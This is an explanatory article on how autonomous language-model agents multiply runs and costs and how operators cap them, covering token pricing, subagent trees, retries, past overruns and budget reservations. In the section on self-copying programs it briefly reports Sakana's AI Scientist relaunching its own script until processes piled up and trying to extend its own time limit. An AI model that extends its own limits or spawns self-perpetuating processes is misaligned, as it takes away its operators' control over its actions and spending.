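# Limiting the resources of autonomous agents that spawn subtasks, resume from checkpoints and run in the background

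## What an agent run is and what it consumes

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. Agents write and test code, search the web and work through large sets of documents, sometimes for hours. Their cost is hard to predict because the model decides as it goes how many actions a task needs. Operators, the people or organisations that deploy agents and pay for what they use, therefore set limits. It is easy to limit one execution of an agent, but some agents can also start other agents, resume from saved state after stopping, and keep working unattended. One request can then lead to a great many executions, and limiting each one does little to limit their total consumption.

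### One run, step by step

A run is one execution of an agent on a task, from start to stop. The ordinary software around the model, called the harness, sends the model its input and either carries out or blocks each action the model picks.

Anthropic makes the Claude models and a coding agent called Claude Code. In an example from Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a request to run the test suite. The harness runs it, appends the output (three failures) to the conversation and calls the model again. The second reply is a request to read auth.ts and its test file, and the harness appends both. The third is a request for an edit and a second test run, in which all three tests pass. The fourth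 reply contains no tool request, only a statement that the bug is fixed, and the harness ends the run.

A step is one model call together with the actions that follow from it, so this run took four steps. The cycle itself doesn't fix the number. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works the same way, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. Anthropic gives "improve this codebase" as an example of an open-ended request that can lead to a long run.

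### Why the same input costs money again at every step

Models read and write text as tokens, integers that each stand for a piece of text in a fixed vocabulary. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts a token at roughly four characters of English, or three quarters of a word. Providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written.

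The model retains nothing between calls, so each call must include the whole conversation so far, with everything the agent has read or written. Bolin concedes that the amount of data Codex sends over a conversation is "quadratic". OpenAI's interface has an option that would reduce the resending, but Codex doesn't use it, mainly so that each request is self-contained and OpenAI need not store the data of customers who have opted out of storage.

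The sum is short. If the first call reads *c* tokens and each step adds *a* more, then call number *k* reads *c* + *a*(*k* − 1) tokens, and *n* calls together read

*nc* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If a run starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions and adds 2,000 per step, the model reads 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2.95 million input tokens over 50 steps and 1,000,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.9 million over 100. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the input by 3.7. At the fiftieth call, the conversation is only 108,000 tokens long, so the model has read each token in it about 27 times on average.

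The steady 2,000 tokens per step is a simplification, since a single action can add far more. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte research paper contains around 125,000 tokens. If the agent fetches one at step 10 of the fifty-step run, it reads the paper again on each of the 40 remaining calls. That adds 5 million tokens, more than the rest of the run uses.

Providers soften this with prompt caching. The provider keeps the processed form of a prompt for a while, and when the next request opens with exactly the same text, it reuses that work. In a growing conversation, as Anthropic's *Prompt caching* sets out, each request reads everything up to the end of the previous request from the cache and writes only the new part to it. On Opus 5.5 a cache write costs $5 per million tokens and a cache read $0.20, a twentieth of the ordinary input price. If every call finds its predecessor in the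 cache, the input for the example comes to this:

| Steps | Conversation length at last call | Input tokens read in total | Price without caching | Price with caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 108,000 | 2.95 million | $11.80 | $1.11 |
| 100 | 208,000 | 10.9 million | $43.60 | $3.18 |
| 200 | 408,000 | 41.8 million | $167.20 | $10.32 |

Caching makes the run far cheaper, but the price still approaches quadratic growth as the number of steps rises. The first doubling of the steps multiplies the cached price by 2.9, the second by 3.2, and further doublings push the factor towards four, because the provider still charges for every cached token on every call. Bolin writes that cache hits make the work of running the model linear, but this describes OpenAI's computation, and an operator planning a budget should use the price list.

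By default Anthropic keeps a cache entry for five minutes from the start of the request that last used it, so a slow test suite can outlast the entry and lose the discount. After 100 steps the example's history stands at 210,000 tokens; reading it from the cache costs about four cents, and writing it again costs $1.05. Any change near the start of the prompt also forces a rewrite. Bolin reports that Codex at one point listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, and that this alone caused cache misses.

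A model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one call, limits how long a conversation can get. For recent Claude models, the window is a million tokens. As a conversation nears the limit, both Codex and Claude Code compact it by replacing the older messages with a summary, then carry on. If a run repeatedly compacts at the same length, its total token use grows in proportion to the number of steps over time, though each step still rereads roughly half that length on average. Compaction therefore keeps token use from accelerating, but it doesn't limit how long the run continues.

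### What else a run uses

Tokens are the easiest resource to count because the provider reports the number used with each reply. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), which proposes formal limits on what agents may use, also lists calls to external APIs, loop iterations, web searches, compute time and money spent on external services.

Most of these come in through tool calls. The test suite in the auth.ts example uses a processor and some memory while it runs, on the operator's own machine or a rented one. Anthropic rents out containers, which are isolated environments for running code, at $0.05 an hour once an organisation has used up its monthly free allowance. For agent sessions that it hosts, it charges $0.08 per hour of active time. A web search costs one cent, and the results then count as input on later calls as well. These charges are small compared with the token bill for a long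 run, but other paid services that an agent can reach may charge much more per call.

Storage use is less noticeable, but it grows as agents leave behind transcripts, build files and downloaded packages. Claude Code can also give a run its own copy of the code repository, which it removes automatically only if the run changed nothing.

An agent run also consumes other people's time and computing capacity. According to Anthropic, one Claude Code command splits a large change into 5 to 30 parallel pieces, each of which ends in a pull request, a proposed change that normally waits for someone to review it. Thirty pull requests may cost a few dollars in tokens but take up a colleague's week. Agents also add load to the websites they search and the test servers a team shares. The operator's invoice includes neither this load nor the review time.

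### Child runs, background runs and resumption

Suppose the user now also asks the agent to review the twenty files that depend on auth.ts once auth.ts works. A single run could review them in sequence. If each review takes ten steps, the reviews would take 200 steps and use 41.8 million input tokens, according to the table above.

The agent can instead start a separate run for each file. A run started by another run is a child run, and the run that started it is its parent. A first run and all its descendants form a run tree. In Claude Code, a child run is called a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent normally begins without the parent's conversation, works from a short description of its task, and returns only a final report. Under the same assumptions as before, twenty children of ten steps each read 190,000 tokens apiece, or 3.8 million in total. The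 parent takes one step per child and reads another 0.58 million, which brings the total for the run tree to about a tenth of what the single run would read. Caching narrows the gap, but the run tree still costs less, at $3.79 against $10.32 for the single run.

So the quadratic growth of a single run is one reason to start more runs. Other reasons are that children can work at the same time, a child can use a cheaper model than its parent, and the user can deny a reviewer the tools for editing files. Since version 2.1.172 of Claude Code, subagents have also been able to start their own subagents, for instance one to verify each fault that a reviewer finds, so the number of runs can grow quickly. Each subagent sends its own requests, which Anthropic counts towards the same usage limits as the parent's.

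A background run continues without a person or a parent run waiting for its result. If all twenty reviews run in the background, the batch takes about as long as the slowest review, and the developer can do other work in the meantime. Since version 2.1.198, Claude Code has run subagents in the background by default, using the foreground only when the parent can't continue without the result. The command-line version of Cognition's coding agent Devin also offers background subagents, and lists the active and completed ones in a panel.

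If the developer's laptop restarts halfway through the fourteenth review, the work on that file and the money spent on it are lost unless the run's state was saved. A checkpoint is saved state from which an interrupted run can continue, and resumption means starting a run again from a checkpoint. Claude Code writes each subagent's transcript to a file and keeps it for thirty days by default. When a subagent resumes, Claude Code reloads its full history, including earlier tool calls, their results and the model's reasoning. People also resume runs that ended normally, for example to ask the reviewer of one file a follow-up question without paying for it to read the file again.

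Anthropic describes resumption as starting "a new run of the agent under the same ID", so one ID can stand for several runs, which matters when counting them. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents can also fork a saved session, so one checkpoint can lead to two separate lines of work. In *Agent libOS*, a research design for the software layer beneath agents, Zhang (2026) writes that a coding or research agent may now be expected to start a child process, save a checkpoint, resume after a failure, and later launch new processes from what it saved.

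### Three limits, and two ways of setting them

A budget is the largest amount of a resource that a run or a run tree may use. A cost limit caps the total money or tokens that the runs in a tree may use. A limit on the number of runs caps how many the tree may contain, or how many may be active at once. A time limit sets a deadline after which no run in the tree may continue. None of these limits can replace the others. A background run that hangs on an unresponsive server may go for days without reaching a cost limit because it uses almost no money or tokens, and an agent can start 300 children in a minute, well before any sensible deadline.

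Operators most often meet a simpler control, a cap on the number of steps in one run. In the auth.ts example, a cap of two tool-using steps would have stopped the agent just before it made the edit. Ye and Tan compared eight widely used frameworks for building agents and found step caps and timeouts in all of them but, by their assessment, no cost budgets or overall deadlines. They were arguing for their own proposal, and their sample did not include Anthropic's toolkit, which has a dollar cap that covers spending by subagents. Both that cap and its step cap are off unless the operator sets them.

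It also matters who applies the limit. Software applies an enforced limit whether or not the agent cooperates, for instance by blocking the next model call. A stated budget is a limit that the operator tells the agent about and expects it to observe. Anthropic offers both. Its task budget feature shows the model a running countdown of tokens so that it can pace itself. *Task budgets* calls this "a soft hint, not a hard cap", since the model may overrun when it is in the middle of something. A separate setting enforces a maximum length for each reply, but it applies per call, so a run of a hundred calls can use the allowance a hundred times. A budget that the user only types into the opening request is less reliable than either, because compaction may drop early instructions from the conversation.

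A stated budget and an invoice may measure different quantities. Anthropic's countdown counts each token once, when it is new to the model, whereas the bill counts it again on every later call. In the fifty-step run, the new tokens total about 100,000, so an agent could stay within a stated budget of that size while its operator is billed for nearly three million input tokens.

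## How runs multiply, and the overruns on record

In the file-review example, one parent started twenty children, which made a run tree of 21 runs. Now suppose that each reviewer may start children too, and that those children may start more. The size of the tree then depends on two quantities. Fan-out is the number of children one run starts, and the depth of a run is the number of parent-to-child steps between it and the first run. If every run has a fan-out of 5 and the harness allows children down to depth 3, the tree contains

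1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 runs.

If each run spawns *b* subtasks down to a maximum depth of *d*, with the first run at depth 0, the total number of runs is (*b*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*b* − 1). With a fan-out of 5, that is 156 runs at depth 3 and 781 at depth 4. If each run is capped at $2, the tree can cost up to $312 at depth 3 and $1,562 at depth 4 without any run exceeding its cap.

### When the model decides how many children to start

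These are worst cases. In practice the model chooses the number of children as it works, and many runs start none. Let *m* be the average number of children per run, with the childless runs included. The first run then has *m* children on average, *m*² grandchildren and so on, and the expected size of the whole tree is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*), as long as *m* is below 1.

That comes to 5 runs at *m* = 0.8, 20 at 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. From *m* = 1 upward the sum is infinite, and only a shortage of something else, such as money or memory, will reliably end the growth. Mathematicians call this a branching process. The formula assumes that all runs behave alike and independently, which real agents won't quite do, but it shows how sharply the total rises as *m* approaches 1.

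Tree sizes also vary widely around the average. If the number of children per run follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, the standard deviation of the total number of runs is the square root of *m*/(1 − *m*)³. At *m* = 0.95, the mean is 20 runs and the standard deviation is 87. About three trees in five contain three runs or fewer. An operator who tries such an agent on a handful of tasks will probably see small trees and conclude that it uses few resources.

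The operator does not set *m* directly either. If reviewers start one verifier per suspected fault, and verifiers do the same, then *m* is the average number of faults a run suspects, and it rises when the agent is given worse code. Resumptions also count towards *m*, since each one is a further run. Suppose that runs start 0.8 children on average, and that the harness resumes the quarter of all runs that crash. The expected total number of runs would be 5 with the children alone and 1.33 with the resumptions alone. Together they bring *m* to 1.05, which makes the expected total infinite.

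### Retries inside retries

Retries multiply in a similar way. Suppose a parent run tries a child up to three times, the child tries each tool up to three times, and the tool's software and a gateway in front of the provider each try every request up to three times. If the provider's service is down, every attempt fails, and one instruction from the parent leads to 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 calls, even though each layer's settings allow only three attempts.

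While the service works, layered retries add very few calls. Even if half of the calls at the bottom fail at random, the four layers make only about two calls per instruction on average, because three failures in a row are uncommon and the upper layers seldom need to try again. A trial on a good day is therefore a poor guide to what retries will cost during an outage. Retrying a whole agent run costs more, because each new attempt also has to read its instructions and files again.

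Agents can also run up a bill without increasing in number. If one agent asks another for clarification and the other replies with a question, the two can go back and forth for a week, and each exchange lengthens the conversation that both have to reread.

### Why nobody can test in advance whether a run will finish

Alan Turing's work of 1936 rules out a general test that a harness could use to identify tasks that would never end and refuse them beforehand. Suppose a checker could take the text of any program, together with an input, and always determine correctly whether the program will finish. A programmer could then use it to build a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and runs the checker on that program with the same text as its input. If the checker reports that the program would finish, Contrary loops for ever. Otherwise, it stops at once.

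When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops if the checker reports that it will finish and stops if the checker reports that it won't. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

The result applies to agents because a coding agent can write and run any program. A test that could always tell whether an agent's task will end could therefore do the same for any program. The result still allows proofs that particular programs finish, such as a loop that counts to a hundred. It also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, but it has far too many possible states for this to help.

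An agent's run is hard to predict because each step depends on replies from websites, test servers and the model itself, none of which exist when the run starts. Software can catch some loops during the run by watching for repetition. But it can miss an agent that keeps rewording the same search query, and it can wrongly flag one that checks every minute whether a slow build has finished.

Software can enforce a limit without predicting whether a run will finish. For a limit of 200 steps, it counts the steps and stops the run at the 200th, which will sometimes stop a run that would have finished at step 201. The counting has to happen outside the agent, because an agent stuck in a loop may keep treating each new attempt as progress.

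### Programs that copied themselves

Programmers faced this problem long before language models existed. On Unix-like systems, a running program is called a process and can create another by calling fork. A fork bomb is a program whose copies keep making more copies. If every process makes one copy per round, there are 1,024 processes after ten rounds and more than a million after twenty. Well before that, the machine usually has no room to run anything else, including the command that would stop the fork bomb. Each process is tiny, so a limit on what a single process may use does not stop the growth.

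Useful programs have got out of hand too. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes experiments at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center with programs that spread across a network to use idle computers. The computers were Altos, which had memory for only one program at a time (Cox, 2008, *Worms and Distributed Computations*). A worm was made of segments, each on a different machine. When it needed another segment, a maintenance mechanism found a free machine and copied the program to it. Shoch and Hupp's applications ranged from a simple test program to a real-time animation system that used several machines. Their paper opens with a passage from a John Brunner novel about a worm that is "indefinitely self-perpetuating so long as the net exists".

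One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running that did nothing except exercise the maintenance mechanism. In the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They concluded that a copy of the program had become corrupted. Each machine that loaded it crashed, which left the worm a segment short, so it tried another machine. They had to use a built-in emergency message that told every segment to stop. About a hundred machines around the building had crashed. The worm had no limit on how many segments it could start, and a count of live segments would not have looked excessive, because it was trying to maintain only a modest number of them.

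Robert Morris gave his worm of November 1988 a safeguard against copying itself too often, but deliberately weakened it. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) puts the internet of the time at over 60,000 computers. *The Internet Worm Program* (Spafford, 1988) describes how the worm started on one or more of them on the evening of 2 November, collected information about hosts, networks and users, and broke into more machines through flaws in their software. Administrators who managed to log in to their struggling systems saw what looked like dozens or hundreds of shell commands.

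Morris had tried to prevent this. According to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?*, which draws on court documents, the worm checked each machine for an existing copy and skipped those that signaled they had one. But Morris worried that administrators would program their computers to send that signal falsely, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received the signal. eWeek calls the ratio a "fatal design flaw".

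The branching formula shows why one in seven was too many. Suppose the worm has already reached every machine it can, so every answer is yes. A copy that contacts *k* machines before it ends will then start *k*/7 new copies on average, so *m* = *k*/7. If *k* is 8 or more, *m* exceeds 1 and the population grows even though there are no new machines to infect.

A program that uses a language model can behave this way without anyone designing it to. In August 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented the AI Scientist, which uses a language model to propose machine-learning experiments, write and run the code for them, and draft a paper on the results. In their paper on the system, Lu and colleagues report that during one run it wrote a command into its experiment script that launched the script again, and Python processes piled up until a person intervened. (In another run the system tried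 to extend its own time limit.) If each launch leads to one more, *m* is exactly 1, which is enough for an endless chain. The relaunched scripts were ordinary processes, so a harness that counted only agent runs would have counted one.

### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) lists 63 confirmed incidents of agents overrunning, drawn from 21 open-source projects between 2023 and 2026. The catalogue, published in June 2026 by independent researcher Sajjad Khan, helps explain why agents overrun in everyday use, but not how often. Khan compiled it as groundwork for a cost cap, which he then builds and tests.

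Khan collected issues, which are public problem reports, from open-source projects on GitHub. He chose agent projects that were starred by at least 1,000 users and either offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway cost. He then searched their issues for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, he kept the 110 that reported a financial loss or a jump in token use, described a specific mechanism, or contained a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem. He counts 63 of these as confirmed incidents, 28 as gaps that a maintainer acknowledged, 14 as requests for a budget feature and 5 as borderline.

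He also grouped all 110 rows by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Rows | Projects affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Poor visibility of costs | 22 | 9 |
| Growth of the context | 13 | 7 |
| Growth of storage | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate cost | 6 | 2 |

Only one row in ten falls under delegation fan-out. The typical fault there is a budget check that works for one child but lets several through when they run at the same time. Retry loops are far more common and can happen with a single agent. Two of the reports describe Claude Code repeating compaction in a loop, and one of those users spent $235 in four days. In the agent framework Mastra, a component that monitors the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single model call, and monitoring became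 the main expense.

To test whether someone else would sort the table's rows the same way, a second rater, Zahid Hussain, coded them without seeing the original codes. Khan reports the result as Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. On the type of case, the raters agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, or 89%. Chance would have given about 35%, so kappa is 0.837, which is high. On the mechanism, kappa was only 0.44. Agreement was good for poor visibility of costs (0.78) and fair for media (0.65), but the other groups overlapped. Khan calls the grouping exploratory. The lead of retry loops over the other groups is therefore a rough impression, and the ranking of the smaller groups means very little.

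The 0.837 applies only to the labels the raters used, which were fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, maintainers' statements and feature requests. By those labels, 82 of the 110 rows are bugs. Khan separately split the rows into 63 incidents, 28 gaps, 14 requests and 5 borderline cases. He describes this split as a coarser editorial grouping, and a simple filter on his published spreadsheet can't reproduce it. Elsewhere in the paper he applies the 0.837 to this split too, but by his own account the raters did not score it, so the figure of 63 is one person's judgement.

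The dates are also odd, because Khan assigns 15 cases to 2026 but places the two searches that supplied 109 of the cases in the summer and autumn of 2025. He does link each row to a public issue, so anyone can check whether a given incident appears there.

The catalogue shows that the same kind of failure recurs in projects that different people built independently. It can't show how often, because Khan looked specifically for projects with signs of budget trouble and then for issues that described it, and he has no count of the runs that ended normally. The catalogue also leaves out closed products, such as Cursor and Replit's agent, and losses that people never reported in public. The yearly totals (18, 25, 52 and then 15 for part of 2026) could simply reflect a growing number of agents, and Khan draws no trend from them.

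To check his method, Khan also chose 20 of the most popular agent projects without first looking for budget problems, and collected 3,461 of their issues. He read 186 and found 63 candidate cases in 12 of the projects. (It is a coincidence that this number is also 63.) This is better evidence that the problem is widespread, but he coded these cases alone and had read the full discussion for only about 25 of them.

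Khan reports finding no overrun that anyone prevented before a user paid for it. His sources were unlikely to include one, because people don't report bills they never received. The sizes of the losses are more informative. The worst case cost one user about $2,150 and dominates the catalogue's total.

### The $47,000 story

The most frequently cited overrun is over twenty times as large. Ye and Tan open their proposal for agent contracts by reporting that, in late 2025, two of a team's four agents fell into a loop of requests for clarification, ran undetected for eleven days and left a bill of $47,000. They state this as fact, citing a TechStartups page dated 14 November 2025 that they attribute to Teja Kusireddy.

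RapidFlow Automation's newsletter *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* traces the story one step further back, to a post by Kusireddy on the website Towards AI. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises an account from a company called GetOnStack. Both give the same weekly costs, so they probably come from one text. ZenML warns that GetOnStack's account also promotes the company's own platform, which was to have built-in spending limits.

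The weekly costs were $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, after which the team found the loop and stopped it. These costs total $25,658, about $21,000 less than the headline figure. Even at the average daily cost of the most expensive week, the eleven days would come to only about $28,900. Some other cost may account for the missing $21,000, but neither retelling mentions one.

Other versions of the story give the same sum but describe different events. Carpenter (2026), in *How an AI Agent Ran Up a $47,000 Bill in 11 Days*, says that all four agents were in a retry loop and that the team had both logging and monitoring, whereas Ye and Tan say it had no real-time cost monitoring. Septim Labs' *The Tokenocalypse* (2026) places the bill at a financial-services firm in the spring of 2026 and blames 23 Claude Code subagents.

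| Account | Agents | What went wrong | Duration | What the account promotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZenML, on GetOnStack | 4, of which 2 looped | Requests for clarification | 11 days | GetOnStack's platform |
| RapidFlow Automation | 4, of which 2 looped | Requests for clarification | 11 days | The newsletter's own agent business |
| Ye and Tan | 4, of which 2 looped | Requests for clarification | 11 days | Their proposed contracts |
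| Carpenter | 4, all looping | Retries | 11 days | A spending meter |
| Septim Labs | 23 subagents | Unattended refactoring of code | 72 hours | A cost guard, for $29 |

The Septim Labs version is inconsistent. In it, the subagents run unattended over a weekend, in the 72 hours before the morning of 1 April 2026. But 1 April was a Wednesday, so most of those hours fell on working days. A later heading dates the episode to 1–3 April, and near the end the $47,000 is given as the cost of a six-hour delay. The account doesn't name the firm. This could be a different incident that happened to cost the same, but it looks more like the figure was reused from another account.

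A loop could cost this much. At the current price of Claude Opus 5.5, a call that reads a million uncached tokens costs $4, so fewer than 12,000 such calls would reach the total, or one every 80 seconds for eleven days. However, none of the five accounts reproduces an invoice, cites confirmation from a provider or names anyone other than Kusireddy who saw the bill. So the story remains unverified, and it should not be used to estimate what runaway agents usually cost.

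### One reporter's bill and one company's survey

A smaller case is much better sourced. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Reed Albergotti (2026), the technology editor of the news site Semafor, describes his own loss. He had used OpenAI's Codex app for months at little cost. After a glitch erased his chats, he reinstalled the app and asked Codex to revive an ambitious project. It ran on a Mac Mini while he spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection, and he didn't check on it.

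The agent got stuck in a loop, reviewing the same data over and over. His account automatically bought more credit in $5 increments, on some days more than 20 times, and he had never set a limit on these purchases. After he got home, he noticed the charges, which totaled just under $500. OpenAI gave no refund.

This is a first-hand report from a named person who puts much of the blame on himself and has nothing to sell, but the cause is still uncertain. The explanation that the agent had taken its prompt "too literally" came from Codex, which had also written the prompt, and a model's account of its own failure is weak evidence. The course of events is clearer. There was one agent and, as far as Albergotti reports, no run tree. A background run went wrong while nobody was watching, and a payment system added money whenever the credit ran low, in charges too small to raise an alarm.

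A survey might show how common such overruns are, which a single case or a catalogue of bug reports cannot. In one that Cognizant (2026) published in November, 97% of organisations had seen an agent session go beyond its expected cost or activity. In 36% of them, a session had overrun badly enough to materially affect the budget or operations. Cognizant, an IT services company, has an interest in reporting large numbers, because its article ends by promoting Cognizant AI Nexus, a product that it says makes AI costs visible and predictable.

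The respondents were 250 people responsible for controlling technology spending, all directors or above, at companies in the United States, Britain and India with at least $500 million in revenue. They were invited by email and answered an online survey between 27 August and 5 September 2026. Cognizant doesn't give a response rate, and people who have had trouble with agent costs may well be more willing to answer questions about them.

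The 97% is the share of organisations that have had at least one overrun, not the share of sessions that overran. Large companies run many sessions, so even rare overruns would produce a high figure. If one session in a thousand costs more than expected, independently of the others, a company that has run 3,500 sessions has a 97% chance of having seen at least one overrun, since 1 − 0.999³⁵⁰⁰ is about 0.97. The wording also covers sessions that cost only a little more than somebody had guessed.

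The 36% figure is more useful because respondents were asked about real consequences, though each decided what counted as material. With 250 answers, sampling error alone is about six percentage points either way. Cognizant also reports that 72% of the organisations were over budget on their AI projects, but it concedes that this doesn't prove runaway sessions were the cause.

The survey also asked which automated controls the surveyed companies had in place. Safeguards that stop an agent when it keeps repeating itself were the least common, at 32%. Only 46% of organisations had defined a point at which a person steps in for most of their workflows. These answers also support the company's sales case, but respondents can more easily check whether a control exists than whether a session cost more than expected.

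## Capping total cost

With a $50 cap on his account, Albergotti would have lost about $50 to his looping agent instead of nearly $500, even if nobody had noticed the loop. To define a cost cap, an operator has to specify the amount, what counts towards it, the period it covers, which runs' costs to add together, and what happens when the total reaches the cap.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes such a cap for agents the company hosts. The operator sets a dollar amount when creating a session, and Anthropic adds up the cost of model tokens, web searches and running time for every agent in it. Once the total reaches the cap, each agent stops before its next model call. The session keeps its history and files and still accepts the results of actions already under way, but it accepts no new instructions. If the operator raises the cap, work resumes automatically, including any loop an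 agent was stuck in.

Anthropic counts spending at list prices, so a customer with a negotiated discount reaches the cap while their bill is still below it. It doesn't count charges from paid services that the agent uses on its own. Operators can also set the cap on a deployment, a standing configuration that starts sessions, but Anthropic then copies the cap to each session and doesn't limit their total. A $20 cap on a deployment that starts 24 sessions a day allows up to $480 of spending a day.

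A limit set in tokens can leave the bill uncertain by a factor of 100. Ten million tokens on Claude Opus 5.5 cost $2 if the model reads them from the cache, $40 if it reads them uncached, and $200 if it generates them.

### Alerts and rate limits

A billing alert sends a message when spending reaches a chosen amount but does not stop further spending. OpenAI also offers a hard limit, and according to its *Spend limits*, requests fail once an account reaches it. Entering a monthly spend limit does not cap spending unless the administrator also turns on enforcement. The automated set-up in OpenAI's *Rate limits and spend with Terraform* creates a rate limit and an alert, neither of which caps the total.

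The way OpenAI's limits work has also changed over time. The programmer Willison (2024) welcomed the introduction of monthly caps for individual projects because OpenAI would reject requests above the cap, so a demo that went viral could no longer bankrupt its author. A user later reported in the OpenAI forum thread *Project limits not being respected* that, according to support staff, project limits now only sent notifications and the documentation was wrong. Another thread, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, quotes a description of the monthly budget in which requests beyond it "continue to be processed without interruption". These are users' reports, not OpenAI's own account, and the company now offers enforcement again. An operator who depends on a cap would still do well to test it with a small amount first.

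A rate limit restricts a customer's usage per minute but not in total. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the lowest standard limits for Opus 5.5 as 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. A stuck agent that sends one 100,000-token request every minute uses a twentieth of the input allowance but, without caching, costs $576 a day until the loop ends. Even a million-token call every 80 seconds, enough to run up the bill in the $47,000 story, would stay within the limit. Tokens read from the cache don't count towards the limit, although Anthropic charges for them.

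Rate limits slow a burst only a little. A customer who used both allowances in full would spend $16 a minute and reach the $500 monthly cap on Anthropic's Start tier in 31 minutes.

### Checking after each call

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to compare it with the money already spent. The software keeps a ledger, a record of spending against the budget, and handles each model call as follows:

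1. It reads the total in the ledger. If the total has reached the cap, it refuses the call.
2. Otherwise, it sends the call to the provider.
3. When the reply arrives, it works out the cost from the reported token counts and adds it to the ledger.

Because the software learns the cost only at step 3, it may admit a call with one cent left and then find that the call cost fifty. Let *B* be the cap, *c* the cost of the most expensive possible call and *n* the largest number of calls in flight at once. When the software admits the last call, the ledger stands below *B*, and at most *n* calls, including this one, are still missing from it. The final total is therefore below

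*B* + *nc*.

Suppose twenty file reviews run at the same time, and each call reads up to 100,000 tokens and writes up to 10,000. On Opus 5.5, each call costs up to $0.60 without caching, so a $5 cap allows spending of almost $17. The operator could compensate by lowering the cap by *nc*, but here *nc* is $12, which is more than the cap.

Anthropic's session budgets work this way. The company says the overshoot is at most one model request for each agent in the session, and gives the example of a session with a 50-cent cap that ends up costing 53 cents. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* gives customers the same explanation for going over a monthly limit. OpenAI's hard limits can also allow a little extra usage, because they don't take effect immediately.

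The overshoot is proportionally larger when the cap is tiny. In *When the docs fall short*, LinuxJedi gave Claude Code a one-cent cap and asked for a 2,000-word essay on bees. The program stopped with a budget error and a reported cost of eight cents. A similar excess would hardly matter for a single agent with a $20 cap.

### Reserving before each call

The software can instead set money aside before the call. A reservation is an amount large enough for the worst expected cost of an action, and settlement replaces it with the measured cost once the action has ended. For a model call, the procedure is:

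1. The software estimates the largest number of tokens that the provider could count in the request and multiplies it by the input price. It then adds the output limit, the maximum length of reply that the request allows, multiplied by the output price. The sum is the reservation, *r*.
2. It adds *r* to everything already spent or reserved. If the result exceeds the cap, it refuses the call, and the provider never receives it.
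3. Otherwise, it records *r* in the ledger and sends the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it replaces *r* with the actual cost, which frees the difference for other calls.

Suppose $1.00 remains and each call needs a reservation of $0.60. While the first call is in flight, only $0.40 is free, so a second call has to wait or fail. If the first settles at $0.05, $0.95 is free and the second can go ahead. Because money spent plus money reserved never exceeds the cap, total spending stays within it as long as no call costs more than its reservation, however many calls are in flight. Steps 2 and 3 have to happen as one indivisible operation, since otherwise two calls could reserve the same money.

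Zhang's design for Agent libOS separates reservations from a preliminary check, which rejects an operation too large for the budget but reserves nothing for one that fits. If the system can confirm that an action never started, it releases the reservation. If the connection breaks and the system can't tell whether the provider did the work, it charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. In Khan's stricter system, a call that fails for any reason forfeits its reservation. Either rule may charge the budget for work that cost nothing, but neither leaves the cost of a failed call uncounted.

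### Conditions for the reservation to hold

A call billed for *I* input tokens and *O* output tokens at prices *p* and *q* costs *pI* + *qO*. Because *I* and *O* are unknown before the call, the software reserves *r* = *pE* + *qL*, where *E* is its estimate of the input and *L* is the output limit. The reservation is large enough if *I* ≤ *E*, *O* ≤ *L* and the prices are right. Settlement also requires the provider to report usage truthfully. Khan's guarantee, which he states for an abstract model of his system, depends on the same four conditions, plus a technical one about the size of the numbers.

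The estimate is difficult because each provider divides text into tokens differently. Khan's default estimator uses the length of the request in bytes and doubles the result for Anthropic's models. The worst undercount he observed, on requests with nested tool descriptions, was by a factor of 1.88, so doubling left a margin of only about 6%. A provider may also add text to a request after receiving it, or change how it counts tokens. Khan found no underestimates when he checked his reservations against Anthropic's token counter, but a Python imitation of his system with a cruder estimator overspent in tests with two providers.

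Hidden reasoning can violate the condition on output. Some models generate intermediate reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it even when they don't return it to the customer. Khan puts this reasoning at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. If the software reserves two cents for an Opus 5.5 reply of up to 1,000 tokens, and the provider also bills for 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the output costs 42 cents. The software can't predict that amount from the visible reply alone.

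Khan holds that the ordinary output limit doesn't cover reasoning tokens. For reasoning models, he recommends relying mainly on the provider's own setting for the amount of reasoning and adding that amount to each reservation. The addition is unnecessary if the provider's output limit covers both the reasoning and the answer, so an operator should check what the limit includes.

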